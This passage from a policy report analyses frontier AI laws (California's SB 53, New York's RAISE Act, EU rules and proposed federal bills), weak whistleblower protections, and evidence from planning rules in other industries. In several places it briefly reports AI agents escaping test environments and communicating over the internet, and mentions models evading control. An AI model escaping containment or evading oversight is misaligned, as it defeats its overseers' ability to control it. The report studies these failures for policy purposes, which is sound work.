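The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California, unlike the other two states, does not expressly ban private suits. The teacher might therefore try to sue under the state's unfair competition law, arguing that Birch acted unlawfully by breaking SB 53. But private claimants can use that law only if they have lost money or property, and she would have lost neither if the model had merely endangered her. If someone used the model to make a pathogen that infected her, she could still sue Birch for negligence, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, but only after she had been harmed.

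All three states let anyone report a critical safety incident. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public, and they don't have to reply. The Aarhus Compliance Committee, by contrast, examines every admissible complaint and publishes its findings.

In the EU, the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models. A business that builds products on Birch's model can complain to the AI Office. If the Office accepted a weak promise from Birch, the teacher in Lyon would probably be unable to challenge that decision in the EU's courts, because it would not concern her "individually". The EU's review procedure for environmental organisations would not help, since it covers only environmental matters.

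### Employees as a partial substitute

Birch's employees can see test results that the company withholds from the public, so protecting whistleblowers partly makes up for the public's lack of access. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation, such as a false statement about the framework. Only "covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a serious danger that breaks no law.

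The difference matters because SB 53 sets no limit on risk. Suppose a marketing manager at Birch learns that the model is much more dangerous than its test suggested, but Birch has followed its framework and told no lies. If she reports the danger, SB 53 does not protect her. It would protect a member of the safety team if the danger was "specific and substantial" and resulted from a catastrophic risk. Even protected employees might hesitate, because they would need reasonable cause to think the risk met a threshold of more than fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage.

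It is unclear how many employees are covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition might include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only part of the safety team.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The amendments removed contractors from eligibility, which matters because companies often use them to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Outside evaluators have no protection either.

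A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. It must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to its directors, except any director the report accuses. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for a temporary court order, which stays in force during an appeal. This right to sue is the main exception to the attorney general's control of enforcement.

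Critics still consider the remedies weak. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, 1% of the maximum fine for violating a framework. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages and that its many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. The Institute for Law & AI believes a dismissed employee could claim damages. This seems more likely, because SB 53 adds its remedies to those in other laws, but an employee might have to go to court to establish it.

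New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of danger to the public. Soder and Prović note that, in Europe, the experts removed whistleblower provisions from the Code. The final text refers only to an EU directive that probably would not protect employees in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

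SB 53 also limits whom an employee can safely warn. Suppose a member of Birch's safety team tells METR, the outside evaluator, that the pathogen test was inadequate, and Birch fires her for sharing sensitive information. The law protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. METR is none of these, so SB 53 probably would not protect her. If she had also told a manager, and that report contributed to her dismissal, she could have a claim. Companies have a legitimate interest in controlling how employees share sensitive material, but METR has found problems that the public could not have found.

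### Whether the open terms can become firmer

The Aarhus Convention's terms became firmer because members of the public brought cases, the Compliance Committee published its reasons, and courts could sometimes force governments to act. The AI laws are strongest on enforcement, which was the Convention's weakest point. The Committee cannot fine anyone, while a California judge can impose a penalty and the European Commission can remove a model from the market.

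But the public cannot start these cases. Nearly all of the Committee's cases came from the public rather than governments. An attorney general has fewer diplomatic reasons to hold back than a government considering a complaint about its neighbour, and California sued OpenAI within four months of the attack. Still, one office with many other duties is likely to bring few cases. It can also decline a case without explaining why, so other developers would learn nothing about what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

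If the attorney general brings a case under SB 53, the court will probably publish its reasons. It must interpret the law "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which should favour a broader reading of the open terms. A settlement that left those terms undefined would be much less useful. For now, the terms seem likely to become clear more slowly than the Convention's did, unless New York's office uses its rulemaking power to clarify them.

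### The case against public suits

Legislators had some good reasons not to let everyone sue. Even a lawsuit that fails can be very expensive for a developer if it delays a launch. If Alder loses $5 million in profit for each day of delay, a two-month delay would cost it $300 million. A rival might fund a lawsuit just to impose that cost. The British government has likewise complained about the cost of legal challenges to roads and energy projects.

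Lawsuits could also expose secrets. To show that Birch's pathogen test was inadequate, the teacher's lawyers would need the protocol and the detailed results, which might help someone make the pathogen or help a rival copy the model. Judges can keep evidence confidential, but every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

Deciding who may sue would also be hard. People near a pig farm have a stronger interest in its ammonia than people in another country, but an engineered pathogen could threaten almost everyone. If exposure to that risk were enough to sue, billions of people could challenge the same model release.

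Private suits might make safety frameworks worse. The attorney general can penalise Alder for breaking precise promises, so Alder already has a reason to write vague ones. If thousands of people could also sue, its lawyers would have a stronger reason to choose vague wording such as Cedar's "meaningful uplift".

These objections are strong against suits that could block a release, but much weaker against a complaints body like the Compliance Committee. Such a body could read unredacted documents in confidence, reject frivolous complaints and publish its reasons without delaying a launch. It would have to work much faster than the Committee, which took about nine years to reach its final findings on access to the EU's courts. Birch could replace its model many times in that time, though a finding on what counts as a "material" risk would still apply to the later models.

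## What process rules have achieved in other industries

Since the 1990s, US factories, slaughterhouses and chemical plants have had to write plans for reducing their risks. In some of these industries, officials can measure the results, such as the pounds of solvent a factory releases or the share of chickens that carry *Salmonella*. Conditions often improved after the planning rules took effect. But the size of the effect varied a lot, and in some of the cases with larger improvements, firms also faced a limit on the harm itself.

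### When planning rules suit an industry

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses rules that require a firm to study its own risks, write a plan to reduce them and, usually, carry out the plan. The duty to write a safety framework is a rule of this kind.

They argue that the right type of rule depends on what a regulator can easily find out. If it can measure the harm, it can set an outcome rule. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, it can identify one good method and require it in a technical rule. Planning rules make most sense when neither condition holds. Meat, for example, may have to leave the plant before the laboratory results come back, and juice makers use different ingredients and equipment. Each firm knows where its own production line is likely to go wrong, so the government requires the firm to look for the problems itself.

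Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, since nobody can reliably measure the risk a model adds. Coglianese and Lazer also consider change over time, and AI changes fast, which weakens the case for a technical rule even though a handful of developers train broadly similar models. So legislators chose roughly the type of rule that the theory recommends.

That choice is awkward because, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, the conditions that prevent a government from setting a limit or naming a method may also prevent it from recognising good management. For example, an official who can't tell how dangerous Birch's model is will struggle to judge whether Birch tested it well.

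### Why a firm might avoid finding out

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's choice into two stages, first whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. In one of their examples, a firm thinks a study has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less.

Now suppose the regulator can force the firm to fix whatever it finds. There is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a problem that costs $2 million to fix and brings the firm no benefit. The study's expected value becomes:

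(10% × $1 million) − (10% × $2 million) = −$100,000

A duty to act on a plan can make the planning worse unless somebody also checks the planning, because the firm is better off not looking for problems it would then have to fix. Coglianese and Lazer think most industries need both a duty to plan and a duty to act on the plan, and a regulator able to enforce both.

SB 53 imposes both duties but lets the company choose its own test. Suppose Alder could pay $2 million for a more realistic pathogen trial, which is 5 percentage points more likely than its current one to reveal a dangerous ability. A bad result would trigger the promised filter and a delay costing $140 million. The more realistic trial would therefore add $7 million to Alder's expected costs, on top of the $2 million. Alder could keep the easier trial, report its result truthfully and follow its framework fully.

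A firm can also leave known hazards out of its plan. It loses little by omitting those that only an expert would notice, because an inspector is least likely to find them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some firms will treat planning as "a paper exercise". A regulator can respond by specifying the plan's contents in more detail, but this reduces the freedom to find a better method that planning rules are meant to give firms.

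### Factories and toxic chemicals

In the early 1990s, fourteen US states introduced laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Under the Massachusetts version, a factory had to track its chemicals, report to the state, look for ways to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify its plan. The factory did not have to carry out the plan or show it to the public, so the law was weaker than SB 53 on both points.

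Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Chemicals cost money, so a plan to use less of them can pay for itself. Between 1990 and 1999, firms in Massachusetts cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% and their emissions by 87%, and the state credited its law with part of the reductions. But as Coglianese and Lazer note, many New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average, so some of the reduction would probably have happened anyway.

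The best evidence comes from a much larger comparison, Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), which used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. The plants reported their releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register. Those subject to planning laws reduced their total releases by more than the others and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe an earlier presentation of this research that put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) compared with similar facilities.

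Simply comparing states with and without planning laws would have been misleading. In *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book to which Bennear contributed, Speir recounts that releases at first seemed to be falling much faster in the states with these laws. But those states had lower releases before the laws took effect, so the laws might not have caused the difference. Following the same plants over time reduces this problem, because researchers can compare each plant with its own past. This method can't rule out the possibility that states with planning laws also inspect factories more often. The laws probably do reduce releases, but the size of the effect is less certain. The effect may also fade, because a factory that has stopped wasting a particular solvent can't make the same reduction again.

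Another weakness is that the factories report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which examines pollution prevention plans, finds that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A factory that had been underreporting might appear to pollute more once it reports accurately.

Other programmes produced weaker results. Coglianese and Nash summarise several studies and conclude that the effects ranged "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent":

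- **Metal finishing.** About 300 firms joined a voluntary programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the industry launched in 1998. They reported large improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme started.
- **Suppliers.** Some manufacturers required their suppliers to adopt environmental management systems. In a survey of about 3,200 facilities, managers at these suppliers reported more progress on energy, recycling and spills than managers at facilities without such systems. They reported no significant difference on other measures. Speir objects that the survey only measured managers' impressions.
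- **The Charles River.** The EPA set a goal of making part of the river in Boston clean enough for fishing and swimming. Water quality improved significantly, but the researchers gave much of the credit to the enforcement of ordinary pollution rules.

Management seems to matter. Speir describes a study of fourteen pulp mills in which the mills with the most committed managers produced only a quarter to a third as much water pollution as those that complied reluctantly. But a law can require a plan much more easily than it can make managers committed to it, and the industry's largest gains over time came when governments tightened their standards.

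### Food safety plans

The closest precedent for a safety framework may be the plan that US meat and poultry plants must write under rules adopted in 1996. A plant must list the hazards at each stage of processing and identify the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, monitors that point and records its response when something exceeds the limit. The plant chooses the limits itself, much as Alder and Birch choose their thresholds.

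After the rules took effect, the US Department of Agriculture found that *Salmonella* in meat and poultry had fallen by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from the seven main foodborne bacteria tracked by health officials fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These before-and-after comparisons had no control group, so changes in farming or cooking may explain part of the declines.

The plans themselves were often poor. In 2000 and 2001, the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. The 47 plants were fewer than 1% of those it inspects and may not have been typical. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether a plan was well designed. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to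 five more years to review all the plans.

Seafood inspections were even less thorough. A Food and Drug Administration inspector visited each processor once a year and examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rules took effect, most processors' plans still violated them.

Contamination fell even though many plans were incomplete, perhaps because an incomplete plan can still be much better than none. A plant that identifies four of its six hazards can control those four. But the department had also set limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* and tested for them, so an outcome rule may have caused part of the decline. The figures can't separate the two effects. This gap in the evidence is important for AI law because the state laws adopted the planning requirement without anything like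 the *Salmonella* limit.

The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal planning rules dates from 1992, so about half that decade had passed before any plant had to comply. Speir reviewed the research in 2007 and considered it an open question whether the second rule, which the EPA adopted in 1996, had improved safety.

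### Environmental impact assessment

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 is perhaps the clearest American example of a law that regulates only procedure. Before a federal agency approves a major project, it must assess the environmental effects and consider less damaging alternatives. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) liken planning rules for companies to this duty on agencies.

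In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a proposed ski resort in a national forest, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Act prohibits "uninformed", not "unwise", decisions. The Forest Service had to study what the resort would do to the local mule deer, but the Court said it could then have lawfully approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost. Similarly, SB 53 requires Birch to assess its model and publish a summary of the result, but Birch can release the model whatever the result.

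The Court made assessments harder to challenge in 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had rejected the railway's assessment for not fully examining the effects of the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that all eight justices who took part voted to reverse the decision. The Court held that judges owe agencies "substantial" deference in such cases, and that the agency did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway.

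The majority called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a defective assessment also need not invalidate a project's approval. Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or created new ones. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a separate opinion that the result "follows inexorably from our precedent", according to the law firm Fredrikson.

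It is hard to establish whether assessments change projects, because nobody can see what an agency would have approved without one. Some of the best indirect evidence comes from the law's critics. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Cato Institute complains that certain lower courts turned a procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". If so, assessments affected what got built, but largely because a project's opponents could sue over gaps in them. This doesn't show that officials made wiser decisions, and some of the defeated projects may have been good.

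Assessments might also improve projects without a lawsuit. An agency can avoid writing a full impact statement if it changes a project enough that the effects are no longer significant, so it has a reason to move a road away from a wetland, for example. The European Code of Practice creates a slightly similar incentive, because a company has less to do if its new model is as safe as a "safe reference model". The American AI laws offer no comparable reward for a safer model.

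Impact assessment got much of its force from opponents who could sue, but under the AI laws the public has almost no way to sue over a gap in Birch's pathogen test. If an attorney general sued, the judge might also defer to Birch's technical choices, though a company with a product to sell has a weaker claim to deference than a public agency.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

Process rules are uneven, but New Zealand's experience with housing suggests that outcome rules are not the obvious alternative. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how the country replaced detailed building standards with a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. The code set goals and let builders decide how to meet them. The government hoped this would encourage innovation and efficiency.

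One goal was for buildings to have "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside, but many new houses lacked it. Water got behind the outer walls and rotted the timber frames, often for years before the owners noticed. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability, about 6% of the country's annual economic output.

The word "adequate" was only part of the problem. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* also points to weak feedback between the local authorities that applied the code and the people who needed to learn from failures. It argues that the new system's designers underestimated its risks, and that insurance and lawsuits did not identify and price the main causes of leaks.

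According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, New Zealand replaced the failed system in 2004 with a more conservative one that was still based on outcome rules.

A rule that AI models must be "adequately safe" could fail in much the same way, because a required result helps only if somebody can check it before the damage is done. A council inspector could look at a finished wall and still not know whether it would leak in five years, and an official looking at Birch's test results may not know whether anyone will use the model to make a pathogen.

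### What frontier AI has in common with the better cases

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) rejects simple lists of the advantages of each type of rule. It advises regulators to consider the problem, the industry and their own ability to enforce the rules. Several things seem to have helped in the more successful cases, although none of the studies isolated their effects.

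| What seems to have helped | Example | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' results in common units | Toxic releases | No common unit for dangerous abilities |
| A limit in addition to the plan | *Salmonella* in meat | None in the state laws; the EU Code lets companies define acceptable risk |
| Savings from carrying out the plan | Using fewer chemicals | Sometimes, but a safeguard can delay a profitable release |
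| Outsiders who can challenge a bad plan | Impact assessment | Very few legal routes |

The third row may matter most. The Massachusetts law could leave factories free to ignore their plans because many of the projects made business sense. Some AI safeguards also make business sense, since OpenAI would have been better off if its agents had stayed inside their test environment, and customers don't want a model that leaks their data. But a filter against pathogen questions mostly protects people who aren't Alder's customers. A company has little commercial reason to look hard for this kind of risk or to act on what it finds, and Coglianese and Lazer say the regulator has the most to do in that situation.

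Regulators of frontier AI have one clear advantage, because there are so few developers. The EPA's accident rule covers more than 15,000 chemical facilities, too many for its officials to study every plan closely. Coglianese and Lazer explain that Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States doesn't, apparently because its regulator lacks the resources. Even a small office could read the five to fifteen frameworks expected under the strictest European rules line by line and send back the bad ones.

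The meat inspectors visited every plant and still missed incomplete plans because they had the wrong training, which suggests that site visits are not enough. An AI regulator would need some of the scarce people who can tell a demanding pathogen test of an AI model from an easy one.

### Why rare catastrophes are harder

Bennear could compare thousands of factories because factories release toxic chemicals all the time. A catastrophe like those the AI laws describe may not happen for decades, if ever. The National Academies recognised in a report on other dangerous industries that it can be inherently difficult to assess rules meant mainly to prevent failures that are already rare (as summarised in the Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries*, 2017).

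Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence that safety frameworks work, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without frameworks and 1% a year with frameworks that work. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82% if the frameworks do nothing and 90% if they work. Someone who initially gave the frameworks a 50% chance of working should raise that to about 53% after ten years without a catastrophe.

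If the absence of catastrophes were the only evidence, it would take almost 300 years to reach odds of 20 to 1 that SB 53 works. A catastrophe in the first year would be stronger evidence, but it would only lower the probability that the law works from 50% to 33%. So neither a decade without a catastrophe nor a single catastrophe would prove whether SB 53 works.

Regulators in other industries partly get around this by studying smaller accidents. Coglianese and Nash describe an analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities. Those were enough accidents to show that plants whose parent companies had more debt relative to equity were more likely to have accidents. Inspectors can use a finding like that to decide which plants to visit first.

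AI companies also have smaller accidents, such as the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI. But because SB 53 requires so few of them to be reported, officials can't tell whether companies with better frameworks have fewer accidents. Even a full count would not be enough, because a company that had twice as many escapes in ten times as many tests would have improved its containment.

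It is also unclear how well small accidents predict large ones. *Salmonella* on a chicken is the same thing that makes people ill, whereas an agent that escapes from a test is a much less direct sign of a catastrophe. For some risks, there may be no small accidents to count. If escapes per thousand hours of testing fell by half, that would be decent evidence that companies had become better at containing their agents, but almost no evidence about whether Birch's model could help a novice make a pathogen.

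## What an outcome rule for frontier AI would need

Legislators in California and New York have voted to prohibit frontier models that pose too great a risk. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024, and New York dropped its prohibition before the RAISE Act could take effect. Members of Congress are now considering bills that would let federal officials block dangerous models. Legislators chose process rules because nobody can reliably measure how much risk a model adds, and any outcome rule has to deal with the same problem.

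### Two bills that prohibited unreasonable risk

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model while such a risk remained. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which legislators softened to reasonable care in August 2024.

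The penalties were much larger than those in SB 53. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If Birch had spent $1 billion on that computing power, it could have owed up to $100 million.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, and he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. His objections mainly concerned the bill's scope and evidence, and he did not argue that "reasonable care" was too vague.

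The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". New York later dropped this prohibition, probably partly because of its vagueness, which Governor Hochul had complained about. The state may also have wanted to match California's law, which has no such prohibition.

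### What "unreasonable" would mean in court

A rule can be open-ended or exact whether it concerns a company's process or the result.

| | Open-ended | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| **Process rule** | Describe how you approach risk thresholds (SB 53) | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days (SB 53) |
| **Outcome rule** | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk (SB 1047) | Keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 (invented) |

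"Unreasonable risk" is no less vague than "approach", but the two terms would require a court to decide different things. If California sued Birch under SB 53's framework duty, Birch could win by showing that it had described its threshold and followed it, whereas under SB 1047 it would have had to defend the threshold itself.

Courts also have long experience with reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Under this test, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the damage it would prevent on average. In 1932, Hand had held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied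 radios at the time, but he did not accept industry custom as a defence. An AI company could likewise be careless even if its rivals took no more care.

SB 1047 also listed four factors, none of them conclusive, that courts could consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. They were the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

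This guidance would still leave a judge short of facts, because honest experts could testify for both sides. Suppose experts estimate that Birch's model, without a filter, has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. A filter would halve the chance, but building it would delay the release and cost Birch $140 million. If the chance is 1 in 100, the filter prevents an average of $500 million in damage a year and leaving it out is careless, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, the filter prevents only $5 million a year and a court might excuse Birch.

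Harbour accidents happened often enough for judges to refine their idea of a careful barge owner, and repeated disputes over actual legal bills clarified what "not prohibitively expensive" means in the Aarhus Convention. Catastrophes are too rare to clarify "unreasonable risk" in the same way, so its meaning would become clearer mainly if officials could bring cases over risky releases before anyone was hurt.

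### A limit of 1 in 1,000

A legislature could avoid the word "unreasonable" by setting a numerical limit, such as prohibiting the release of any model whose yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. That limit is exact, but the estimate for Birch's model ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so whether Birch complies depends on how the law treats the range. The table assumes that the experts think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 1,000, and that they spread their uncertainty evenly across each tenfold step.

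| Figure the law compares with the limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1 in 10,000 | Birch complies |
| Middle estimate | 1 in 1,000 | Birch is exactly at the limit |
| Average | about 1 in 465 | Birch breaks the law |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 100 | Birch breaks the law |

The average is above the middle estimate because the higher risks have more effect on it. A legislature could choose one of these figures in advance, but it would then be deciding how cautious to be about uncertainty. The experts would still disagree about the range.

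More tests would only partly narrow the range. For Birch's model to contribute to a catastrophe, someone has to want to make a pathogen, get past the company's monitoring, succeed in a real laboratory and release the pathogen where it kills many people. Birch's trial with novices gives some information about the laboratory work and almost none about the other steps. Even if the highest plausible figure for each of the four steps is only about three times the lowest, the combined estimate varies by a factor of about 100.

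Aviation regulators use numerical limits. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration treats a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system as acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such an estimate with the measured failure rates of pumps and sensors. A similar estimate for frontier AI would also have to account for people who deliberately look for ways around the safety system, such as someone trying to make a pathogen.

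The estimate leaves the evidence evenly balanced on whether Birch's risk is above or below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Birch can release its model if the regulator must show that the risk is probably above the limit, but not if Birch must show that it is probably below.

The difference grows if the law demands more certainty. Suppose one side must prove its case with 95% confidence, and the estimate still spans a factor of 100. If Birch bears the burden, it can release the model only once the top of the range falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If the regulator bears the burden, it cannot stop the model until the range rises to between about 1 in 1,260 and 1 in 13. Two laws with the same limit could therefore allow very different risks.

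The burden of proof also affects how much a company wants to learn about its model's safety. If the regulator has to prove danger, Birch gains from leaving the range wide and has little reason to pay for a better trial, whereas a better trial might get its model approved if Birch has to prove safety. Requiring companies to prove safety will also block some safe models, and would amount to a ban if no company could meet the burden. In this example, half the models with Birch's estimate would be within the limit, and their users would lose the benefits.

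A limit on each model's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If 20 models each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% a year and 18% over ten years. A legislature that wanted to limit the total would have to divide the permitted risk among companies, including any that entered the market later.

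### Limits on what officials can measure

A more practical outcome rule would limit the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which is narrower than the chance of a catastrophe. No company in SaferAI's study had set such a limit, but a law could. Suppose the limit for a filter on pathogen questions were 1 success in 100 attempts. If skilled testers failed about 300 times in a row, they could be 95% confident that the filter met the limit against the methods they used. An official could check the result before the model went on sale, whereas New Zealand's inspectors could not check in advance whether a wall would leak years later.

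The rule would have to specify the testers' skill level, time and tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which other software they connect to it. Testing a model on its own might reveal little about what it can do with access to laboratory software. Companies could also train a filter to recognise the official test questions.

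Even a good test would cover only the dangers that its designers had thought of. Birch could pass every test on pathogens and still release a model that evades its control. The law would therefore have to keep the wider duty to look for risks and add measurable limits to it.

### Principles first, exact rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to start without such numbers. It defines principles as open-ended requirements, such as keeping frontier AI systems safe and secure, and rules as exact ones, such as testing for dangerous abilities with a specified protocol. Exact rules are easier to enforce and make companies' obligations clearer, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more work to enforce.

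They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely supervise how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Over time, the law should probably rely more on exact rules, though they accept that some requirements could be exact from the start.

This advice depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Finally, they assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty.

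Most of these assumptions still look right in late 2026. Ziosi and colleagues found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI, which they attribute to the pace of change. Some companies revised their frameworks to reserve the right to lower their safeguards if rivals did, which supports the assumption about incentives. The assumption that regulators can judge practices is more doubtful. American meat inspectors struggled to recognise bad safety plans, even though they had far more examples to learn from than any AI regulator has.

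The state laws follow only part of Schuett and colleagues' advice. They let companies decide what open-ended duties require, but California makes no official responsible for the close supervision that was supposed to check the companies' decisions. The advice therefore supports SB 53 less than their preference for principles might suggest. The European arrangement, in which the AI Office can question a company's reasons, is closer to what they recommend.

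The move to exact rules also depends on knowledge growing faster than the technology changes. That seems to have happened most clearly for the containment of tests. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could describe how agents reached the internet and communicated with one another, and OpenAI announced specific improvements. Legislators could now plausibly write technical rules that require isolated networks and constant human monitoring whenever a company tests a model's hacking ability with its filters off. Evidence about the yearly chance of a catastrophe has grown much more slowly, and each new model makes some of it obsolete.

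### Who would decide under the federal proposals

The federal government is already making some of these decisions without a published standard. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria". If the government holds back a company's model on this basis, the company cannot tell how much safer the next one has to be, and its rivals cannot learn from the decision how safe their own models must be.

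Three bills, none of which is law as of early December 2026, would put release decisions on a firmer legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, leaves the most to companies. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) has a definition of catastrophic risk that closely follows the one in the state laws. Large developers would need a safety framework that met minimum requirements set by the regulator, and a yearly independent audit. The text also refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so someone would again have to interpret "acceptable". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a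 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this version "a visibility bill at heart", though one with a "big stick", which is an emergency power to stop a model. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would bear the burden of justifying an emergency order. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package (press release, Targeted News Service). The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and compared the lack of rules for AI with Congress's failure to regulate social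 media.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would give government staff the largest role. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the bill is meant to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise". Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have covered a case like Hugging Face's.

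The bill would also allow limits on the growth of models' abilities, or on the resources a company puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power or on the number of AI agents doing research would be much easier to check than a limit on catastrophic risk, though less directly connected to safety.

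In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes combining mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies with a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training, rather than only release, could prevent a model from escaping during tests. But officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, so their estimate of its risk would be even more uncertain.

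The proposals would treat Birch's evenly balanced evidence differently.

| Proposal | Who decides whether the model is safe enough | Likely result for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Birch, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Release, because the Secretary has to justify an order |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, before release | No release until Birch wins approval |
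| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Depends on the standards officials write |
| Amodei's plan | Birch, after outside tests, unless the government intervenes | Depends on who has to justify intervention |

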